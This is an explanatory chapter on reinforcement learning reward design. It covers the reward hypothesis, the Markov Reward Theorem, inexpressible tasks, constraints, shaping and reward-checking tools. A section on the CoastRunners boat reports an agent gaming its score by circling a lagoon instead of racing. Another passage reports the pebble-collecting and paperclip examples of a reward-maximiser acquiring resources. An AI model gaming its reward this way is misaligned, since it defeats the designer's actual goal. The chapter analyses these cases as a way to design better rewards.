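Recent language models provide weaker evidence of new strategies. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to backtrack and check its work without worked solutions to copy during this training. The Qwen2.5 model that Morris and colleagues trained by adjusting 13 parameters improved from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, and from 30.0% to 54.5% on a similar set, AMC23. These models may have learned to use methods already in their pretraining data, since people backtrack and check their work in written mathematics.

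## Checking whether one reward can express the goal

Before writing a reward, a designer can ask whether any reward would express what they want. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If this is true, a suitable reward always exists, and a designer whose agent pursues the wrong thing should look for a better one. Otherwise, some goals need a different kind of specification.

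*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions under which one reward can express a goal. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are full records of what the agent observed and did. Since results are often uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences.

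### Four axioms of rational preference

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences between gambles. Suppose a company's robot might deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or lose it.

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the company prefers one of them or is indifferent. It must be able to compare a late parcel with a scratched one, even if it decides they are equally bad.
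- **Transitivity:** if the company prefers on time to late, and late to lost, it also prefers on time to lost.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better. If the company prefers late to lost, it also prefers a coin toss between late and on time to a coin toss between lost and on time.
- **Continuity:** some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, a late delivery might be as good as a 90% chance of an on-time delivery and a 10% chance of a lost parcel.

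In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed on the side that gives the shared outcome, the choice makes no difference. If it landed on the other side, the company gets whichever remaining outcome it chose, so it should choose the one it prefers.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them. Such a function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and the company always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If an on-time parcel has a utility of 1 and a lost one has 0, the break-even gamble above gives a late parcel a utility of 0.9.

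These axioms already guarantee that some reward can express the goal. After each step, the designer can set the reward to the change in the utility of the agent's whole history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the final history. But calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened. Guaranteeing a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires another axiom.

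### When a Markov reward exists

Bowling and colleagues call the extra axiom temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent goes through a step t and then has future A or future B. The axiom requires t to multiply the difference between the two futures by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are. In terms of utility,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Preferences don't come with numbers, so the formal axiom says the same thing with gambles. The agent must be indifferent between these two:

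- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by A, and otherwise B
- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by B, and otherwise A.

For example, let t be a wait with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.5, and let A be worth 10 and B worth 4. After the wait, A is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and B is worth −1 + 2 = 1. With chances of two thirds and one third, the first gamble is worth ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 4 = 4 and the second is worth ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 10 = 4.

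The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and following history h. Applying this formula repeatedly gives the discounted return. To derive it from the axioms, let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. The equation for the difference becomes u(t, then A) − u(t) = γ(t) · u(A), and r(t) is simply u(t). Conversely, if the formula holds, r(t) cancels when we subtract one future from the other, which leaves the axiom.

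The preferences determine the discount factor here, and it can vary from step to step. For example, it can be 0 at the end of an episode and 1 everywhere else.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a weaker axiom, memorylessness, under which the ranking of two futures doesn't depend on how the agent reached the present. Goals that satisfy this axiom can also be expressed with a reward for each step and a multiplier on future rewards, but the multiplier can be greater than 1. One reward is therefore most likely to fail to express a goal when the past changes which future is better.

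### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for such goals in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three things a designer might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared
- a similar ranking of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in an attempt.

They proved that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward, using an either-or example that works for all three.

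Suppose a robot passes through room A and then room B, and turns on a red or a green light in each. The designer wants the colours to differ. The state records only which room the robot is in, and the colours don't affect where it goes. Let 1 stand for red and 2 for green, so that V12 is the value of choosing red in A and green in B. Then

- V12 = R(A, 1) + γR(B, 2)
- V21 = R(A, 2) + γR(B, 1)
- V11 = R(A, 1) + γR(B, 1)
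- V22 = R(A, 2) + γR(B, 2).

Adding the first two lines gives the same four terms as adding the last two, so

V12 + V21 = V11 + V22.

If both mixed policies were better than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two are equal, so no choice of rewards can express the task. If the robot goes back and forth between the rooms indefinitely, each reward is multiplied by the discounted number of visits to its room. That number is the same for every policy, so the two sides are still equal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't help.

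The lights also violate temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. Green is the better choice in room B after red in room A, but red is the better choice there after green.

A small change to the task can make it expressible. Suppose the designer accepts anything except two green lights. No reward works if the three acceptable policies must be equally good, because the equation then gives two green lights the same value. But if each acceptable policy only has to be better than two green lights, a reward of 1 for every red light is enough. With γ = 1, the acceptable policies total 2, 1 and 1, and two green lights total 0.

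Another inexpressible task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, when the state is only the agent's position. The acceptable policies are to go always up, always down, always left or always right. If all four are optimal from every starting cell, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so an agent that zigzags does just as well. In a DeepMind post about the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the similar task of going all the way round a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise.

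A task can also be inexpressible because it concerns a state the agent never reaches. Suppose the designer wants the robot to behave a certain way in a locked room. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in what the robot would do there, because both produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences for this reason. This seems reasonable, since a designer who thinks the door might open can include that possibility in the environment.

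Abel, Dabney and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the problem became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this experiment how often designers would face this problem.

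### A test for a suitable reward

For a finite environment with known transitions, the paper provides an algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from one of them in exactly one state, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted.
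2. Write each policy's value as the sum of these numbers multiplied by the unknown rewards.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values and the others to have values lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that give the largest ε. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

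The algorithm can ignore policies that differ from the acceptable ones in more than one state. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. A series of these improvements that turns an unacceptable policy into an acceptable one must pass through a policy that differs from an acceptable one in only one state, and the algorithm has already checked those.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, but that input can be very large. With 20 states and two actions, there are 2²⁰ (over a million) deterministic policies, so even listing the acceptable ones may be impractical. If the rewards can take only certain values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known polynomial-time method solves every case.

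The designer can also combine the constraints from several environments and look for one reward that works in all of them. This can fail even if each environment has a suitable reward. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms using two buttons. In one building, button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In another building, the buttons are swapped. The designer wants the robot to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first building, this policy takes the robot to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 works. In the second building, the same policy takes it to room 2 and keeps it there, so room 2 must have the higher reward.

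The proof covers only rewards that depend on the room. A reward for pressing the right button would work in both buildings. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but don't prove it. A designer who rewards only results should check that the reward still expresses the task when the agent's actions have different effects.

### Risk, strict priorities and incomparable values

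*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that three natural kinds of task have no scalar Markov reward: those with several objectives, those that involve avoiding risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its charger. This conclusion is compatible with the Markov Reward Theorem, which implies that a goal has no Markov reward if it breaks one of the axioms. Researchers still disagree about whether such goals are reasonable.

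In an example about risk from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The designer wants to maximize the mean of the total minus λ times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, or λ > 2. An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't follow this policy, whatever Markov reward it is trained on. If the state includes the first number, the reward can be higher for choosing the opposite.

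A single reward can still express many cautious goals. For example, a company that values its second million less than its first can use a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, as long as the state includes the running total.

Independence rules out some preferences that many people have. The economist Maurice Allais observed that people often prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They may also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair of options replaces an 89% chance of €1 million in both of the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain €1 million to prefer the 11% chance of €1 million too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this as a real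 restriction on the goals a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues reply to the more general objection that people are irrational by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave when pursuing them.

Continuity rules out strict priorities. If a taxi company would never accept any extra risk of injury to save time, no gamble involving injury is as good as arriving late. A reward can only approximate this priority with a large penalty. If the reward subtracts 1,000,000 points for an injury and 1 point for each minute of delay, the best policy will increase the risk of injury by just under one in a million to save a minute. The company may find this acceptable, since it already accepts some risk by sending out taxis at all.

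Completeness fails when someone can't compare two options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mention happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. Incomparability is different from indifference. If city officials are indifferent between a quieter tram and a more private ticketing system, making the tram slightly quieter should make them prefer the tram. If it doesn't, they may have no ranking of the two. A reward will still assign numbers to both, and the agent will act on those numbers even though nobody has decided how much privacy to give up for a quieter tram.

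### The dispute over whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, make the different claim that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence. Lecture slides from McGill University illustrate the argument with AlphaGo. Earlier researchers had treated the tactics, endgames and shapes of Go as separate problems. Training AlphaGo on the single objective of winning gave it a better understanding of all three.

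In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the use of a single number. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that a reward can be a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't select every reasonable compromise. For example, suppose three delivery policies have these scores:

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weighted score, with weight w on speed |
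|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

For any w, either the fast or the careful policy scores at least 5, so the balanced policy is never selected. However, a single reward equal to the lower of the two totals would select it, with a score of 4 against 0 for each of the others. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums but not to scalar rewards in general. Strict priorities are a stronger theoretical objection to scalar rewards, because no single number represents them exactly.

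Vamplew and colleagues also use biology to argue against a scalar reward. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. The brain may compare these drives on something like a common scale, but their relative weights change, as when food becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can also depend on hunger if the state includes it, which weakens the argument.

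Their practical arguments seem stronger. With separate scores, an agent can learn policies for several trade-offs and switch between them when priorities change. People can also see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Their safety argument concerns an example that Silver and colleagues use to illustrate how a simple reward could produce general intelligence. An agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects, and learns to use tools and persuade people to help. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. As they acknowledge, having several objectives doesn't guarantee safety, but it lets designers represent the harm that a count of pebbles leaves out.

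TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the reward-is-enough claim as so vague that it means almost nothing. Knowing that some reward could produce a behaviour is also of limited use to a designer. As Vamplew and colleagues observe, describing a squirrel as maximising survival doesn't provide a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

### Adding memory to the state

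If the past determines which future is better, the simplest remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. For the lights, the state in room B can include the colour in room A, and the designer can then give a reward of 1 if the new colour is different. For the grid, the state can include the agent's last move.

Extra memory makes the state space larger, so the agent usually needs more experience. Remembering the colour of each of ten earlier rooms multiplies the number of states by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The agent also needs access to this memory. If only the designer's software remembers the colour in room A, the same action in room B will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the agent will have no way to tell which to expect.

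A reward machine keeps the memory small by recording only progress through the task. It consists of a few stages, rules for moving between them, and rewards that depend on the current stage. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen, then the office, then its charger, in a building with 100 positions. The machine needs four stages: nothing done, kitchen visited, office visited and finished. Combining them with the positions gives 400 states, far fewer than the number of possible routes. But the designer has to define the stages and reliably detect when the robot reaches each one. A machine with a fixed number of stages also can't count without limit.

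Memory can't fix every goal. If a city can't compare privacy with quiet, recording more of the past won't supply the missing preference.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Designers often want to maximise one quantity while limiting another. A constrained Markov decision process represents this with a main reward and one or more separate limits, usually on the average totals of other quantities.

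Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd or a long route around it. The short route earns 10 points and causes an average of 0.5 near misses per trip. The long one earns 6 and causes 0.1. The company allows an average of at most 0.2 near misses. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, the problem is to

maximise 6 + 4p, subject to 0.1 + 0.4p ≤ 0.2.

The limit requires p to be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and earns an average of 7 points.

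A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a price for each near miss. The combined objective is

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2) = 6 + 0.1λ + (4 − 0.4λ)p.

If λ is below 10, the last term is positive and the robot should always take the short route, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 10, it should always take the long route and earn only 6 points. At λ = 10, the last term is zero and L is 7, the highest average reward the limit allows. The multiplier is also the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit is loosened, so allowing another 0.1 near misses per trip would raise it by about 10 · 0.1 = 1 point.

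In practice, the designer doesn't know λ in advance. Training can alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ, raising it when near misses exceed the limit and lowering it when they don't. Suppose each adjustment is 10 times the difference from the limit. A round on the short route raises λ by 3, and a round on the long route lowers it by 1. The robot ends up taking the short route in about one round out of four, so near misses average out to the limit over the rounds. But if the designer keeps only the last policy, the robot will always take the same route.

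Putting the final multiplier into an ordinary reward doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 10 per near miss, the short route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the long route is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Every mixture of the two is also worth 5, including mixtures that break the limit. Bowling and colleagues cite Csaba Szepesvári's finding that combining the rewards into one can't, in general, turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

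They also show that constraints can violate independence and continuity. In this example, the company prefers the long route because always taking the short one breaks the limit. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the robot has no delivery that day, and so earns no points and has no near misses. Always taking the short route on the remaining 30% of days gives an average of 3 points and 0.15 near misses, which is within the limit, while the long route gives an average of 1.8 points. The company now prefers the short route, even though nothing about a day with a delivery has changed.

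Bowling and colleagues find it hard to accept a goal that depends on alternatives that didn't happen. Their objection is more convincing for some limits than others. If a factory has an annual emissions cap, quiet days leave more room for busy ones. But the possibility that the robot might have stayed at home doesn't make a pedestrian in the crowd any safer. For that kind of harm, the company could instead set a limit for each trip or an explicit penalty for each near miss.

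### Keeping several rewards separate

A vector reward consists of several numbers, such as scores for safety, travel time and energy use. Vamplew and colleagues propose learning a set of policies for different trade-offs, selecting one, and reviewing the results so that people can change the selection or add an objective. If an agent can't tell which trade-off people would want, it can shut down safely or leave the decision to them. Vamplew and colleagues note that there may not always be time for this, such as when a parrot flies into a factory's production line.

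This flexibility leaves more combinations of weights to consider. Even three objectives with weights in steps of 10% give 66 combinations, although many may lead to the same policy. The agent also needs a rule for choosing when the objectives conflict. Vector rewards can express goals that scalar rewards can't, but Bowling and colleagues point out that those goals violate at least one axiom. If the company's trade-offs satisfy all five axioms and aren't going to change, a single reward can express them. Separate rewards are more useful when priorities may change, or when the people responsible for the trade-off aren't training the agent.

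## Writing a reward function by hand

Knowing that a suitable reward exists doesn't tell a designer what it is. A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as the distance a car covers minus a penalty for each collision. A careful designer works in this order:

1. State the true measure of success.
2. Decide whether the agent can learn from that measure directly.
3. If it can't, add guidance, but keep it separate from the true measure.
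4. Before training, calculate what the reward gives for a few good and bad attempts.

### The true measure of success

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) takes from two standard textbooks the rule that a reward function should reward the outcomes its designer wants, not the behaviour expected to produce them. For a self-driving car, reaching the destination without hitting anyone is an outcome, while keeping to the middle of the lane is only a way of achieving it. A car rewarded for keeping to the middle would lose reward by moving over for a cyclist.

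Even listing the outcomes is difficult. Knox and colleagues mention progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Official statistics cover few of these. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive between disengagements, which occur when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions. Knox and colleagues also propose using a currency as the unit of reward, so that each weight becomes a claim about how much money a minute's delay or a dented door is worth.

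People without training in AI can write rewards for simple tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) had non-experts direct an agent either by setting goals, listed as facts that should be true at the end, or by assigning rewards. Participants did about as well with rewards as with goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks involved no chance events, so participants did not have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

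To check whether an agent can learn from the true measure, the designer can let it attempt the task before training and count the successes. If it almost never succeeds, demonstrations or easier practice tasks are worth trying before extra rewards, because demonstrations and practice tasks don't change what counts as success.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored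 on average 20% more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as guidance that changed the best policy. A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose a boat can circle for ever and earn 1 point every 5 steps, or finish the race after 20 steps and earn 10 points. With γ = 0.99, circling is worth

0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4,

while finishing is worth 10 · 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2. An agent that circles has therefore learned the task correctly as written, and a better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

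Adjusting the discount factor or the prize for finishing is a fragile solution. At γ = 0.95, finishing is worth slightly more than circling (3.6 versus 3.4), but at γ = 0.9 circling is worth more (1.4 versus 1.2). Raising the prize to 24 points also works at γ = 0.99, where it makes finishing worth 19.6, but if the agent finds a loop that takes 4 steps instead of 5, circling is worth 24.4. It would be more reliable to reward only finishing, or to reward each target only once and record in the state which targets have been hit.

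OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, having people evaluate whole episodes, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It also warned that, with the last approach, an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where much more is at stake.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

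Adding rewards to guide an agent towards success is known as reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the boat is to the finish. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus a bonus of

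γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the term for the latest state approaches zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Since −Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on what the agent does, the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount.

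Suppose the fourth buoy on the course has a potential of 4 and the fifth has a potential of 5. With γ = 0.99, moving from the fourth to the fifth earns 0.99 · 5 − 4 = 0.95, and moving back earns 0.99 · 4 − 5 = −1.04. The round trip has a discounted total of 0.95 − 0.99 · 1.04 ≈ −0.08, so the boat gains nothing by going back and forth. If the designer had instead given 1 point for each forward move and no penalty for going back, the boat could have collected that point repeatedly.

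A good potential can make learning much easier. If Φ were equal to V*, the value of each state under the best policy, then the reward plus the bonus would be

R(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

By the Bellman equation, this reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train an agent, but even a rough estimate of V* can give the agent useful feedback long before it finishes the task.

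Potential-based shaping doesn't correct a faulty reward. In the boat game, it subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both returns, 19.4 and 8.2, so circling still earns the higher return. A misleading potential can also slow learning. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the exit can draw an agent into a dead end next to the exit. The best policy is still to take the long way round, but the agent may need many more attempts to discover this.

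The guarantee also requires the bonus to use the same γ as the agent's return and final states to have a potential of zero, because any other final potential adds or subtracts real reward. For example, if an episode stops at a time limit while the boat is near the finish, a high potential there rewards the boat for getting close. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) also proves that, for tasks without an end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve every ranking of attempts only if the attempts have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, differences in starting potential can reverse the ranking.

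### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions, none of which depends on the choice of learning algorithm. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

| Check | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving, not an outcome | Separate them from the true reward and use a safe method, or remove them |
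| Order of preference | Two attempts that people and the reward rank differently | Change the reward to agree with people |
| Risk | A higher tolerance for accidents than people accept | Change the weights |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in the trained agent that raise its return | Remove the incentive |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no effect on the reward | Add it |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that count the same thing | Remove the overlap |
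| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaved well | Tune only the guidance, or correct how the reward measures outcomes |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending conditions or step length | Write them down with the reasons |

The check on risk uses the continuity axiom from the previous section. Suppose a car gets 10 for a successful trip, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If a fraction q of its trips end in a crash, driving is worth

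10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q.

This is above zero until q reaches 1/3, so driving earns more than staying parked until one trip in three ends in a crash. At that rate, if each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 25 kilometres per crash (two full trips and half of a third). To make the car stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 1,000,000.

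Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and studied 10 of them closely, often by writing to the researchers. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as penalties for changing lanes or bonuses for steering straight. Eight of these were in the papers studied closely, and none of those eight papers explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One did mention that its car didn't take the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre.

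For 9 of the 10 papers, the researchers could estimate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. The other two failed the check on risk. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable.

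The figures for human drivers are rough estimates, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The papers also describe research projects, not cars on sale. But the gap is so large that better estimates of human driving would hardly change the conclusion.

One defence of small crash penalties is that a large one may teach an unskilled agent never to move. In the simplified model described earlier, penalties above a certain size can indeed prevent learning altogether. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for training then depends on how well the agent drives, even though a crash is equally bad whatever the agent's skill. They suggest first setting a penalty that reflects how bad a crash is, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. The designer can also start with a policy that already drives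 reasonably well.

A designer can use the same kind of comparison on a trained agent. If a car keeps swerving, the designer can calculate the return of one of its trips and of the same trip without the swerve. If the first return is higher, the reward probably encourages swerving. These calculations take little effort, but someone has to think of the comparison or see the behaviour. Someone at OpenAI would have had to imagine a boat circling the lagoon before calculating the score for it.

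### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Teams from eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, and changed the weights or terms until the agent drove well enough.

Designing a reward by trial and error can overfit it to the test conditions. A designer usually tests rewards in short training runs with one algorithm, then trains the final agent for longer, and the agent may then find behaviour that never appeared in the tests. If researchers compare several algorithms on the tuned reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for the shaping part of a reward, which is only there to help the agent learn. They also accept changes to the true reward if watching the agent has taught the designer something about what success means.

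Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in computer experiments that a reward can overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings. They found similar evidence when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each state-action pair separately, even though the agent maximises total reward.

A reward function can rank every state correctly and still favor the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent should spend as much time as possible not being hungry, and a designer gives it 1 point per step for being fed, 0.6 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. If the agent eats for 5 steps and then spends 5 steps hungry and thirsty while fetching water, it earns 5 points every 10 steps. If it stands next to the water and never eats, it earns 6, so the reward function favors always being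 hungry.

Fitting a reward to a particular agent isn't always a mistake. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, cite an argument by Singh and colleagues that an agent with limited abilities may do better on the true reward if it trains on a different one. Finding the best reward to train on is called the optimal reward problem:

choose r to maximise the true return of the policy that this agent learns from r.

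For example, the earlier agent that had to reach the bottom of a column had no reason to move toward it from further away when γ was 0. A point for every downward step would get it there, even though the designer cares only about the last cell. However, the best r depends on the agent. A reward that makes up for one agent's short-sightedness may encourage a more far-sighted agent to move up and down collecting points. Designers who keep the true reward separate from r can choose a new r when they change the agent.

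Some tools now have a language model write the reward function. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, note that most reward design tools, including those based on language models, require reinforcement learning runs that are too slow for interactive use. Such tools seem to automate trial and error without removing its risks. Rani and colleagues add that the model has to translate a person's request into an objective, and the request may not contain enough information. If someone asks for a parcel to arrive quickly without mentioning that it is fragile, the model has to guess. A reward written by a language model therefore needs the same checks as one written by a person.

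### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

A designer can extend the check on preferences from one pair of attempts to many. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well the order given by a reward matches a person's order. It is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that only the reward treats as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person does. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. It requires no training run and no known true reward.

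With the driving reward above, a successful trip is worth 10, a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 7, staying parked is worth 0, and a crash is worth −20. A sensible person would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash, but would otherwise rank the outcomes in the same order. The two rankings match on five pairs and differ on one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The score is fairly good even though the rankings differ on safety, because the formula counts all pairs equally.

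In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a game in which an agent has to find food and water on a small grid. They also saw 12 attempts at the game, ranked by a supposed expert. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranking, 93% when they also had the score, and 95% when a chart of the disagreements was added.

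These participants only had to choose between finished reward functions, and the expert's ranking came from the game's true measure of success. A real expert would make mistakes and might leave out something important.

In the more demanding 2026 study, another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One researcher had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave to the attempts, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

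The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In the group without the score, the standard error was also 20 percentage points. With five participants, that means one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more participant had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. Participants with the score also rated their workload 30% lower, although they adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

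Because of this effort, Muslimani and colleagues also trained networks to produce a reward with a high score. The score itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so it has no useful gradient. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each agreement or disagreement with

tanh(α · (return of the preferred attempt − return of the other)),

which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and more steeply for larger α. Since no pair can count for more than 1, a single wrong label has a limited effect. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards did as well as or better than ones trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

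### Treating the written reward as evidence

Most agents treat the written reward as a complete and correct definition of what the designer wants. In inverse reward design, the agent instead treats it as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the environments the designer had in mind. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward was written for clear weather. The reward may not include a term for slowing down on wet roads because the designer had only dry roads in mind.

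The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in the training environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the behaviour the written reward produces there).

A larger β means the method assumes a more reliable designer. The method then uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose there are two candidates for the true reward. Driving fast on a wet road is worth 10 under the first, which ignores whether roads are wet, and −30 under the second. Driving slowly is worth 6 under both. The designer never saw a wet road, so both candidates explain the written reward equally well, and each keeps its initial probability of 50%. Driving fast on a wet road is therefore worth −10 on average, less than the 6 for driving slowly, so the car slows down.

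Averaging isn't always cautious enough. If the second candidate had a probability of only 5%, driving fast would be worth an average of 8, and the car would speed up. A planner that compares the worst cases would still slow down, but it would be overcautious elsewhere. Either way, the list of candidates must include one in which wet roads matter, so the designer still has to realize that rain might be important.

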